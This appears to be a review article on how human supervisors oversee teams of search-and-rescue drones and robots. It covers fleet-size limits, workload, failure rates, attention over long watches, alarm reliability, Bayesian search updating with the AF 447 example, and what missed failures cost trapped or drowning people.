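With five drones, the pilots often adjusted routes to finish a building sooner, but with 15 they left most of the work to the software and dealt with alerts. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist, and said of real flights that "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator". Two pilots suggested controlling the drones in groups, for instance one group per building, which is how the Fort Campbell commanders worked.

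The FleetScape drones covered more ground with each increase in fleet size, but people in the RoboLeader experiment found fewer targets with eight ground robots than with four. The results probably differ because the RoboLeader participants had to spot the targets in the video themselves, whereas the FleetScape drones only had to photograph each point. Adding drones may therefore increase the area a team photographs but reduce the number of people the supervisor finds in the pictures.

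### When the number of robots changes

A fire service's robot team rarely stays the same size for long, because drones land to change batteries, some break down, and more may arrive with another crew. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether a change in team size adds to the operator's workload beyond the effect of the number of robots itself.

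Researchers recruited 34 people online for two studies using seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a screen. The drones came in four colours, and one disappeared partway through each clip. After each clip, the viewer named the missing drone's colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared results for clips that had the same number of drones but followed clips with different numbers. For example, a viewer might see 12 drones after a clip with 10, 12 or 14. In one study, 16 people saw 4 to 20 drones, with changes of two at a time. In the other, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16.

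Small changes had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. After a small increase, people rated the workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the effort from the larger group had carried over. When the number changed by eight or more, both workload effects disappeared, but people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

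A change in the number of robots seems to add slightly to people's load. Hunt and colleagues graph the differences but report no significance tests. Their explanation is that a large change makes people start afresh, but the carry-over might also be a rating habit, because someone who has just given a clip a 5 may be reluctant to give the next one a 3.

They suggest adding robots gradually and removing them in larger groups, so that the drop is big enough to clear the leftover load. Adding robots gradually is sensible for a fire service, and workload in ASSURE's model was also higher when more drones took off at once. Removing them in groups is harder to justify, because taking several drones out of a search at once leaves a lot of ground unwatched and only slightly improves how the supervisor feels.

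A seven-second clip also poorly represents a full shift. Hunt and colleagues used the vanishing drone to measure how many moving objects a person can keep track of. They say they did not intend it to represent a real breakdown, which software could often flag.

### Two people with 24 robots

A fire service could put two people, rather than one, in charge of a larger robot team, and they could either divide the robots between them or share them all. Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared these arrangements in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, using a simulated urban search with 24 pairs of people, most of them strangers to each other.

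Each pair of people had 24 ground robots that explored on their own. The people looked for victims in the video and marked them on a map, which often meant steering a robot back for a better view. In half of the pairs, each person had a separate sector with 12 robots and could not see the other person's video. In the other pairs, either person could see and control any of the 24 robots. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions.

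The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, missed or marked in the wrong place. But people who shared the robots reported a lower workload, and the busier member of each pair benefited most. Pairs who shared robots also talked more, for an average of 178 seconds per session compared with 53. Among these pairs, those who talked more made fewer errors. The researchers' explanation is that people corrected each other's mistakes, which is reasonable, but the finding is only a correlation.

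Michael Lewis's group at the University of Pittsburgh, which supplied the simulator, got a similar outcome in an earlier experiment. Performance was about the same in both arrangements, and workload was slightly lower when people shared the robots. The group also found that automatic route planning improved the results but might weaken situation awareness.

These findings slightly weaken the case for larger crews. Pairs who shared a pool of robots did not miss significantly fewer victims than pairs with separate sectors, even though sharing gave every picture a second possible viewer. Perhaps both people were too busy. They steered robots by hand for an average of 1,055 seconds when they shared and 1,167 seconds when they had separate sectors. The statistical test treats these as figures for each person, so people spent, on average, at least 70% of a session steering, and while steering they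 could do little to check a colleague's robots.

Gao and colleagues built a queueing model to find out when sharing helps. In the model, victims seen on camera wait for a person to deal with them. Two people with separate sectors each have their own queue, while two people with a shared pool have one queue between them. In one test, the second person took up to six times as long over each victim. That person was busy about three times as long as the partner with separate sectors, but only about 1.5 times as long with a shared pool. Sharing also helped when most of the victims were in one half of the area. It helped less when the work was evenly spread, and separate sectors could then balance the work better if one person sometimes slacked off.

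The model reproduced the experiment's results, but this is weak support because the researchers had set many of the model's values from the same data. The general idea is the same as a bank's single line for all its counters, where the next customer goes to whichever teller is free. On a grass fire, the work is unlikely to stay evenly divided. If the wind pushes the fire towards the east flank, the supervisor of the western drones should be able to take over some of the eastern ones. The pair would need a rule about who is looking after which drone, and some pairs in the experiment made one up as they worked.

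Gao and colleagues also tested alerts for people who had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. They chose this limit because previous work suggested that people become less likely to find anything the longer they search the same picture. In one version, the software only suggested moving to another robot. In another, it switched to a randomly chosen robot five seconds later, whatever the person was doing.

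Neither version of the alert changed the number of victims found. With separate sectors, people marked a victim an average of 103 seconds after the victim appeared on camera when they had no alerts, 88 seconds with suggestions and 129 seconds with forced switches. The researchers think that a forced switch interrupts people's work and that they then need time to regain their bearings. A rescue service that wants such an alert should therefore let the supervisor ignore it. With a shared pool, the alerts did not significantly change these times, possibly because one person could attend to a victim while the other was busy.

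### Why limits of 4, 10 and 100 can all be right

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, can rise from 4 to 100 with the same person and the same interaction length if each robot can work alone for longer. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, a supervisor can handle 4 robots that each work alone for 90 seconds, 10 that work alone for four and a half minutes, or 100 that work alone for about 50 minutes.

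Real drones vary widely in how often they run into problems. In FleetScape, a drone lost its GPS position about once every 17 minutes. Delivery companies expect an unexpected event about once a week for each drone, and most of those need no human help. The number of drones one person can supervise in one of these systems is therefore a poor guide to the number in the other. Firefighting drones that fly through smoke and gusts near the ground will probably need help more often than Wing's delivery drones.

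The task affects a supervisor's workload even when the robots are equally reliable. ASSURE used the same modelling program for a wildfire case and a delivery case. Workload was often too high with four cooperating wildfire drones but generally manageable with many more delivery drones.

Researchers also mean different things by saying a supervisor can handle a fleet. FleetScape alone could support a limit of 5 drones if the aim is to know the state of each one, 10 if it is to keep output per drone high, or 15 if it is to cover the most ground. The Wing and Fort Campbell results rest mainly on estimated workload. The FAA's usual limit of about four concerns only safe flight.

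Researchers could settle the dispute by measuring the share of robot failures that a supervisor detects in time to act, for teams of different sizes on the same search. They would have to cause the failures deliberately, including ones that trigger no alert, such as a frozen camera, and set in advance how quickly the supervisor must respond to each. They would also have to count the missing people the team finds, because a supervisor could detect every failure by watching the robots and ignoring the search.

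If f is the number of failures per robot per hour and d is the share that the supervisor detects in time, the number of undetected failures per hour is

U = Nf(1 − d).

A larger team has more failures, so more go undetected even if the supervisor stays just as alert. Suppose each robot fails once every two hours. A supervisor who detects 90% of the failures among four robots misses one about every five hours. If the same person detects only 75% among ten robots, they miss one about every 48 minutes, which is more than six times as often with two and a half times as many robots.

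About 60 planted failures for each team size would be enough for such a test to tell a detection rate of 90% from one of 70%, by the usual statistical standards. With three failures per session, that means 20 supervisors for each team size, or fewer if each does several sessions.

If detection stayed high as the team grew from four robots to forty, that would be strong evidence for having a single commander. If it fell steeply once a person had more than one robot, that would support using separate crews. If it stayed high only when software shared the monitoring, that would favor adding an artificial team member.

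## Whether a supervisor notices a failing robot

The detection rate d in the formula for undetected failures is an average over very different faults. How easily a supervisor notices a fault depends first on what the display shows.

When a drone loses its radio link, the control station immediately turns the drone's symbol red and sounds a tone. With an announced failure like this, the supervisor doesn't have to discover the fault, but still has to work out which drone the tone refers to and deal with it before something else comes up.

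When a robot's battery drains too fast, the reading is on the screen the whole time, but no alarm sounds until it crosses a limit. To catch the fault early, the supervisor has to look at the reading twice and realise that it has dropped too far in between. In NASA's wildfire simulation, only two of ten pilots without an assistant acted on a fault like this.

The hardest faults to notice are those that leave every reading normal, such as the frozen camera or a drifting position estimate. If a drone's position estimate is off by 40 metres, the map shows the drone on its planned line while it photographs the neighbouring strip. A detector can also stop recognising people, perhaps because the light has changed. It then draws no boxes on the video, just as it would over an empty hillside.

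A supervisor can discover these faults only by comparing two sources of information, such as the picture and the moving symbol on the map, or the raw video and the detector's output. Few people make such comparisons unprompted when everything seems to be working, and the three pilots who missed the tilted cameras during the Hurricane Ian response did not do so.

Software can move a fault from one group to another. For instance, an alarm for unusual battery drain would turn a visible fault into an announced one.

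### How often robots fail in the field

The best-known failure rates for rescue robots are more than 20 years old. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a thesis, examined 44 failures of ground robots from 13 studies of urban search and rescue and military work. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure. Physical failures most often came from the control system and the effectors (the parts a robot uses to move or handle things). *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) covered 15 models of robot, including those at the World Trade Center and 13 robots used regularly over two years.

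Rates like these matter much more for a large team than for a single robot. If each robot fails once every M hours on average, N robots produce N/M failures an hour. If the failures are also independent and equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least one in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−Nt/M).

If each robot fails once every 20 hours on average, a team of 50 has 50/20 = 2.5 failures an hour, and the chance of at least one in a given hour is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. For a team of four, the chance is 18%. The supervisor of 50 robots should therefore assume that something is broken at any time, while the supervisor of four could go a whole shift without a failure. Real failures also come in clusters, as when gusts at Fort Campbell brought down several drones within minutes.

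Newer data come from Sentry, an underwater research robot. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports on 445 dives up to 2024. Something did not go to plan on 192 dives (43%), but only 24 (5%) ended early. Sentry was deployed for about 5,400 hours, so there was one dive with a problem for every 28 hours deployed and one that ended early for every 225. Some dives had more than one problem, so the average time between problems was less than 28 hours.

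These figures show how often a robot can go wrong and still finish its mission, but they can't be used to predict failure rates for firefighting drones, which face smoke and gusts instead of deep water. On one dive, an added sensor caused so much drag that Sentry drifted off its survey lines, yet it completed every level of the survey. A supervisor who saw only that the mission was complete would not know about the gaps between the lines. Thierauf and Scheutz also describe "degradative" failures, which have not yet noticeably affected the robot's operation. These are close to silent failures, but the researchers don't report how many there were.

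### Fading attention on long watches

In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber et al. (2019) had 131 students supervise four simulated military drones for two hours. The workload was deliberately light, at about two small tasks a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, and the student had 20 seconds to decide whether it had marked the right ones. The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for half of the students and about 87% of the time for the rest.

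The table shows how accuracy on the tank photographs changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations (a measure of spread). By convention, a change of 0.8 or more is considered large.

| Minutes into the watch | Software right 60% of the time | Software right 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| 30–45 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 |
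| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 |
| 105–120 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

With the less reliable software, the students' performance held steady for 45 minutes, declined for an hour and then recovered completely. Wohleber et al. attribute the recovery to motivation, since the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Some of the changes may reflect harder photographs. On the easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, both groups did worse in the same two early periods, which suggests that the material varied in difficulty. But harder photographs can't easily explain why performance fell so much further after 90 minutes in the group with the less reliable software.

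NASA's 15-minute missions and the seven-minute FleetScape sessions were both shorter than the time it took for attention to fade in this study, so a supervisor in the second hour of a search may miss more than supervisors did in those experiments.

The students also accepted the software's recommendations on the tank photographs less often as time went on, although one might expect tired people to rely on it more. The researchers think that checking the software may have felt like another task, so the students began to ignore it. Fatigue could therefore reduce how much software helps a supervisor, as well as how well the supervisor watches the robots.

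Operators of the Predator, a US Air Force drone, work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting, according to MIT News. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues simulated this kind of work in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). People supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

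The participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He checked the system at regular intervals and gave it just enough attention to help when needed. Four of the top five performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That conclusion is fair for a system that needs input every 10 minutes or more, but it is less reassuring for a fire, where a drone could drift towards a helicopter between two checks. If a fault appears at a random moment and the supervisor checks at regular intervals, the average delay before the next check is half the interval. Checking each drone every four minutes means an average delay of two minutes and a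 maximum of four, even if the supervisor notices every fault shown on the screen.

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013) compared four-hour sessions with and without alerts meant to bring people back to the task. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can stay focused. A service that adopts alerts should probably let each supervisor adjust them.

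### Why people miss rare failures

People who seldom find what they are looking for become worse at finding it. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tested this by asking people to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had learned not to expect a tool, so they stopped searching sooner.

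A supervisor of reliable robots sees few failures and will miss a larger share of those that do occur. Fewer failures will still go unnoticed in total than with less reliable robots. The same is true when people search pictures for tools. If 1,000 pictures contain 500 tools, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 undetected, but if they contain only 10, a 30% miss rate leaves three.

Researchers have trouble studying rare failures because they need enough of them to count. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, and even the most reliable display was wrong 5% of the time. In NASA's simulation, something went wrong on every 15-minute mission. By contrast, a supervisor of four robots that each fail once in 20 hours would have one failure to notice every five hours on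 average. Supervisors of real teams therefore probably notice a smaller share of failures than people in laboratory studies do, at least when the fault raises no alarm.

A fire service can simulate faults so that supervisors encounter them more often. Airport security systems similarly insert false images of weapons into X-ray pictures to keep screeners alert. A control station could occasionally freeze the picture from a robot, then restore it and tell the supervisor what had happened. This would also measure how many frozen pictures the supervisor notices. The simulations would have to stop during an active rescue, when a frozen picture could hide a real person.

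### Taking over again after a failure

When software chooses a drone's route, a supervisor who steps in has to find out where the drone was going and why before deciding what it should do next. Someone steering the drone would already know, having chosen the route. People removed from a task in this way can be slow to diagnose a fault and out of practice at fixing it by hand.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which people supervised a simulated system with the help of software that diagnosed faults but was occasionally wrong. About half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Those with the most automated version also did worse when they had to return to manual control. The researchers recommended a medium level of automation where people need to keep their manual skills.

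Manzey's participants were not supervising drones, and the evidence from robot teams is less direct. In the experiment with 24 ground robots, when software forced people with separate sectors to switch robots, they marked victims later, perhaps partly because they needed time to understand the new robot's situation.

A medium level of automation would also limit the size of the team, because supervisors can look after fewer drones at once if they sometimes have to fly each one by hand to stay in practice. Fire services could instead maintain manual flying skills through regular training and let the drones fly themselves during a search. However, that training would not help the supervisor know what a drone was doing when it failed.

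### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alarm can sound for a real fault (a hit), stay quiet during one (a miss), sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or correctly stay quiet. Designers set a threshold for how strong the evidence of a fault must be before the alarm sounds. Lowering this threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

Suppose a program compares each picture from a drone with the one before and gives the pair a score for similarity. Frozen pictures score high, but so do some pictures from a working camera over a dark, quiet hillside. Assume that the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. Among 1,000 pairs of pictures, 10 come from a frozen camera. Two possible thresholds would then give these results:

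| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 7% | 7 | 3 | 66 |
| Low | 93% | 31% | 9 | 1 | 305 |

The lower threshold detects two more frozen pictures but produces 239 more false alarms. Even with the higher threshold, only about one alarm in ten is real, because working cameras are much more common than frozen ones.

How well the program can tell the two groups apart is a separate matter. Researchers measure it with

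d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The high threshold gives 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and the low one gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. The threshold only exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both, the program needs better evidence, such as whether the drone moved between the two pictures.

False alarms also change how people respond to real alarms. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested 39 student pilots who each flew one simulated drone. The pilots had to steer it to its targets, look for small camouflaged objects and watch a set of gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred during the experiment. If a pilot missed one for 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded.

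One group had no early alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. At low workload, every group detected every failure. The results at high workload were very different:

| Early alarm | Failures detected | Average response time |
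|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s |

Busy pilots did much worse with either imperfect alarm than with none. Pilots who had heard several false alarms took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then spent about seven more seconds checking whether the fault was real. Pilots with a perfect alarm took an average of 4.5 seconds to look.

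Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked at the gauges promptly when it sounded, after four seconds on average. They also kept checking the gauges when it was silent, for 18.6% of the time compared with 13% for pilots who had no alarm. They found fewer of the camouflaged objects, 61% compared with 89%, although the differences between the groups on this task were only marginally significant. In a search, a supervisor who spends more time checking the drones may find fewer missing people.

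The experiment involved only one drone, and each group had about ten pilots. A 60% reliable alarm is also a bad one. Wohleber et al. cite a later review of 20 studies, by Wickens and Dixon, which found that such aids are worse than having no aid when they are less than about 70% reliable. But false alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare. The hypothetical frozen-picture program is right about working cameras 93% of the time, yet it still sounds 66 false alarms for seven real ones.

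### Explaining the drones' decisions

If a drone suddenly changes course, the supervisor may not know whether it has found someone or malfunctioned. One remedy is to have each drone give the reason for its actions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recordings of simulated searches that lasted about 90 seconds each. An explanation might be that a drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower to see better.

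The software gave too much explanation in an early trial with 26 students, and 83% of them could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers then shortened the explanations to a brief label beside each drone and kept the detailed box for decisions in which the software had low confidence.

Seventy-eight people recruited online each watched one of five recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. After each recording, the viewers described what had happened. When two events occurred together, 64% of the online viewers who saw short labels understood both, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. Each recording had only about 16 online viewers, so this is a difference of two or three people and only weakly supports short labels. A more reliable finding may be that few people checked the evidence. In the recordings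 with two simultaneous events and a mistaken drone, only about 20% of the online viewers reported looking at the video from both drones.

The seven experienced viewers noticed some types of failure more readily than others. In one recording, a flashing icon indicated that a drone needed manual control to prevent a crash, and six of the seven noticed. In another, a drone misidentified an object as a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven believed that a person was there, although they could have checked the video. Supervisors would probably find it even harder to notice that a detector had missed someone, because they would have no detection to check.

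Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept mistakes. Their experiment cannot establish this because every recording included some explanation. Their advice to put the picture beside the claim is still sensible, since it makes checking quicker. Saving the details for low-confidence decisions is riskier, because a confident but wrong detection would get only a short label when the supervisor most needs a reason to look.

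This study measured what people understood as well as what they thought of the display. But the viewers could not take any action. Unlike a supervisor two hours into a quiet search, they also knew that something would happen within a minute and a half.

### The Aalborg search display

*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) tested a display from Aalborg University in Denmark with ten Swedish professionals from the police, sea rescue and other services, who averaged more than ten years' experience in search and rescue. They supervised simulated drones on two missions of about ten minutes, one with a heat map showing where a lost person was most likely to be.

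The researchers froze the screen three times per mission and asked about the drones and the messages. The professionals answered 98 of 180 questions (54%) correctly. When asked about the notification icon, only two of the ten could tell which drone had raised an alert. So a supervisor can be unsure where to look even after the system reports a failure. The overall score is harder to interpret because some questions tested memory of the display, such as the colour of the latest message, and a supervisor can forget that colour and still know which drone is in trouble.

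Ahlskog and colleagues report that the heat map reduced workload and increased trust. The fall in workload was slight, and they give no significance test for it. Of the 12 statements they used to compare trust, only one showed a significant difference. If the heat map had no effect and the 12 answers were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The researchers did not measure how many drone failures people detected, so the experiment can't show whether the heat map helped people detect them.

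In interviews, participants complained that there were too many messages and asked for sound alerts. One wanted each warning to stay on the screen, in a scrollable list, until the user dismissed it. This is only one person's opinion, but if a warning disappears before anyone reads it, the failure becomes as hard to notice as one that triggered no warning. Some participants suggested limiting the team to four or five drones, and several wanted to be able to stop a single drone or send it home.

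### How much a supervisor needs to know

In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that the awareness a person needs changes during a mission. They disagree with the assumption behind most displays, that more awareness is always better. They interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots in different fields. A supervisor needs to know very little about a drone flying an easy route without trouble, but much more if the drone enters smoke or the software becomes less dependable.

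In their framework, problems come from a gap between what a person knows and what they need to know at that moment. The knowledge may be missing, late, wrong or incomplete, and the person may then miss an action, delay it or make a mistake. Too much knowledge can also add to the person's load. Lateness is especially useful for studying robot teams because researchers can measure the time between a robot needing help and the supervisor realising it. Some of the same researchers had already measured this delay in an earlier experiment with remote robots.

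The framework is based on what people remembered and thought about their work, not on a test of how many failures they detected. It also leaves a practical problem, because a display that shows less when all is well relies on software to detect trouble. In a silent failure the software detects none, so the display would hide the frozen camera when the supervisor needs to see it.

A fire service could avoid this problem by linking the checks to decisions instead of faults. For example, before the commander moves an engine off the east flank, the display could show when the picture of that flank last changed. If that was four minutes ago, the supervisor has a reason to look again, even though no alarm has sounded.

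## What an undetected failure costs the people at risk

Someone pinned under a floor slab or floating in the sea can't tell the commander that a drone flew past, whereas a customer whose parcel lands in the wrong garden can complain and get another. The person in danger usually can't get out alone, and often nobody else is there, which is why the service sent a robot. People on the spot make a large difference to survival. According to *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*, companions dug out buried people after a median of 10 minutes, compared with 90 for organised teams, and the people companions reached were 2.9 times as likely to survive.

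In *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020), Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues concluded that robots could search on their own but that people still had to carry out the rescue. If a robot misses someone, no rescuer sets out for that person. The commander can send another robot after discovering the fault, but cannot recover the lost time.

### Updating the map after an empty search

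Search planners divide the ground into areas and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each. After an empty search they lower the figure for that area and raise the others. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, set out the rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem. For a single area it is

p′ = p(1 − POD) / (1 − p × POD),

where p is the probability before the search, p′ is the probability after it, and POD is the probability of detection, the chance that the search finds the person if the person is there.

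Suppose there is a 0.40 probability that a lost walker is in an area, and a drone searches it with a probability of detection (POD) of 0.80. If the drone finds nothing, the planner's estimate that the walker is there falls to 0.08/0.68, or about 0.12. But if the camera was dead, the search could not have found anyone, so the probability is still 0.40 even though the teams have moved on to other areas.

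A cautious planner might allow for a 10% chance that the camera was dead. The POD is then 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and an empty search lowers the probability that the missing person is in the first area from 0.40 to 0.16. This small correction can change where the next drone goes. Suppose the remaining 0.60 was spread evenly over six other areas, at 0.10 each. If the planner trusts the camera, each of the six rises to 0.15 and the first area, at 0.12, becomes the last to be searched again. At half an hour per area, a single drone takes three hours to get back to it. With the 10% allowance, the first area is at 0.16 and the others are at 0.14, so the planner searches the first area again immediately. A different drone should do this search, in case the first one's camera is dead.

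The POD of 0.80 may be little better than a guess. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* called for experiments on how well searchers detect people on land and for better ways to estimate POD in land searches.

### The Air France wreck in a searched area

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have sent out sound under water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and passed close enough to the wreck to hear them, but detected nothing. Sonar searches elsewhere also failed. In 2011 the French accident investigators used a new probability map by Stone and colleagues and found the wreck within a week, almost two years after the crash.

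The investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it did not transmit. Stone and colleagues think that both beacons had failed, and the map they made on that assumption gave the wreck's location a high probability. The fault was in the beacons and the ships' sensors were probably fine, but the empty search misled the planners just as a search with a dead camera would.

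The analysts had been more suspicious of an earlier search. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. The analysts thought this so unlikely for an effective search that they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If q is the chance that an effective search misses its target, the overall chance of a miss becomes 0.7 + 0.3q. Under that assumption, a nominal POD of 0.80 falls to 0.24, and the empty search in the lost-walker example would lower the probability only from 0.40 to 0.34.

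In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh argued that the wreck would not have been found if the planners had ruled out the area already searched. In the formula, a POD of 1 makes p′ zero, and no later empty search elsewhere can raise it. A planner should therefore never mark an area as certainly clear just because a drone found nothing there.

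*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says it would have been better to estimate the location and the chance of beacon failure together. In the lost-walker example, an empty search raises the chance of a dead camera from 10% to 14%, because a dead camera never finds the walker, while a working one would about a third of the time. Several empty searches by the same drone in places where the walker was likely to be would be a good reason to check its camera.

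### Delay under earthquake rubble

Older figures suggest that the first day matters most. *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)* cites a comparison of earthquakes in China, Italy and Armenia between 1976 and 1988, in which 85–95% of the people who were pulled out and survived came out within 24 hours. In earthquakes in Turkey and China, only half of those trapped for two to six days survived. Rescuers usually reach the easiest cases first, so these figures don't show how the odds of survival change with each hour trapped.

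After the earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023, many trapped people were still alive after the first day. *6 February 2023, orthopedic experience in Kahramanmaraş earthquake and surgical decision* (Kundakci, Mirioglu and colleagues, 2023) covers 233 hospital patients with crush syndrome, in which damaged muscle releases substances that can harm the heart and kidneys. The patients had spent an average of 42 hours under rubble, and 72 needed amputations. One patient in *Earthquake victims in focus* had been trapped for 222 hours, and the researchers recommend searching for at least ten days.

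Yeşil and Yaman (2026), in *Golden Hours in Disaster Response and Early Clinical Outcomes*, examined 63 patients who reached a hospital in Diyarbakır within 24 hours. Damaged muscle releases the enzyme creatine kinase, and patients who arrived after more than six hours had about 25 times as much of it in their blood as those who arrived sooner. Yeşil and Yaman found no significant link between arrival time and death, but only three patients died.

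They also left out seven people who died before doctors could complete their tests, all of whom had been trapped and had arrived after more than six hours. Counting them gives nine deaths among 38 late arrivals (24%) and one among 32 early arrivals (3%), a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Delay may not fully explain the difference, because the late arrivals were much more likely to have been trapped. On the other hand, hospital records leave out everyone who died in the rubble.

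Suppose that six hours after an earthquake, a ground robot with a frozen camera reports that a stairwell is empty when someone is trapped there, and the crew moves to the next street. The trapped person may survive if someone checks the stairwell again that night, perhaps with damaged kidneys or without a leg, but will probably die if the building stays marked as clear.

### Delay in cold water

People in cold water have much less time. *Computational insights into survival durations and prehospital interventions in accidental cold-water immersion* (Junaid and Mahmud-Or-Rashid, 2024) estimates survival times using a computer model of body cooling. At 5°C, the average was 136 minutes in still fresh water and 111 minutes in salt water. Actual survival times vary widely between people, but the three-hour wait in the lost-walker example would be longer than either average.

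*The Impact of the Improved Search Object Detection on the SAR Action* combines search and survival in one formula:

chance of success = POC × POD × S(t),

where POC is the probability that the person is in the area and S(t) is the probability that they are still alive at time t. With a POC of 0.40, a POD of 0.80 and an invented 90% chance of survival, a prompt search has a 29% chance of finding the person alive. If the first drone's camera is dead and the next search comes when the chance of survival is down to 30%, the chance of success is only 10%, even though the second drone works perfectly.

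Those times apply to someone who stays afloat. A person under water has only minutes. *The experience of drowning* cites a study of people whose hearts had stopped, in which all those alive a month later had been found within 20 minutes, and three quarters of them within 10. Very cold water can extend these limits. A supervisor who takes two minutes to notice that a drone's picture has frozen uses up a fifth of those 10 minutes. The same delay matters much less for someone floating in water at 5°C. A service should therefore give one supervisor fewer drones for a beach rescue than for an offshore search.

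### The Channel search of November 2021

A disaster in the English Channel shows what happens when a search service wrongly believes it has found everyone. On the night of 23 to 24 November 2021, an inflatable boat carrying at least 33 people from France to Britain filled with water. Two survived. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a British public inquiry, examined the response. The search used only crewed craft: a Border Force cutter and a coastguard helicopter.

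The helicopter probably searched the right area, but it had little chance of finding people in the water. Nobody had told its crew that a boat was sinking. They flew tracks 0.7 nautical miles apart, a recommended spacing for finding small boats, and found several boats. In the poor visibility, they would have had to fly almost directly over a person in the water to see them.

The search's probability of detection (POD) was much lower for people in the water than for boats. With invented PODs of 0.80 for an intact boat and 0.05 for a swimmer, finding nothing would reduce a 0.40 probability that the target was in the search area to 0.12 for the boat but only to 0.39 for the swimmer. The coastguard had done no formal search planning, so it could not tell how much an empty search should lower these probabilities. When neither craft found a sinking boat and the calls stopped, the coordinator did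 not seriously consider that the people might already be in the water.

The coordinator also mistook another boat for the missing one, although the details did not match. The day shift relied on the handover and incorrect records, and closed the incident. Nobody looked for the people in the water between 06:46, when the cutter ended its search, and 12:57, when the coastguard learned that a fishing vessel had found bodies.

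The Cranston Inquiry's expert on survival thought that most of the people were probably still alive when the cutter arrived at about 03:24, that some lived until around 07:00, and that a smaller number lived until the early afternoon. The inquiry concluded that an adequate search that day would have saved more lives, but it did not say how many.

The inquiry attributed the errors to an overwhelmed control room, weak supervision and a widespread belief that callers exaggerated their distress. It did not blame either crew, and the aircraft's equipment had not broken down. Robots would not have removed the problems the inquiry identified. A drone team told to look for boats could have flown the same pattern perfectly and marked the same water as searched.

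### Missed failures at a fire

If a drone misses a fire, smoke or flames will eventually reveal it, so the harm depends on how much the fire grows before somebody sees it. A missed person, however, tends to become harder to find alive as time passes.

If a fire spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of the time elapsed. At one metre a minute in every direction, it covers about 300 square metres after 10 minutes and 5,000 after 40. Wind and slope change the shape and usually the speed. Missing a hotspot at a remote lightning strike would lose most of the benefit of Aspen's plan to reach such fires early.

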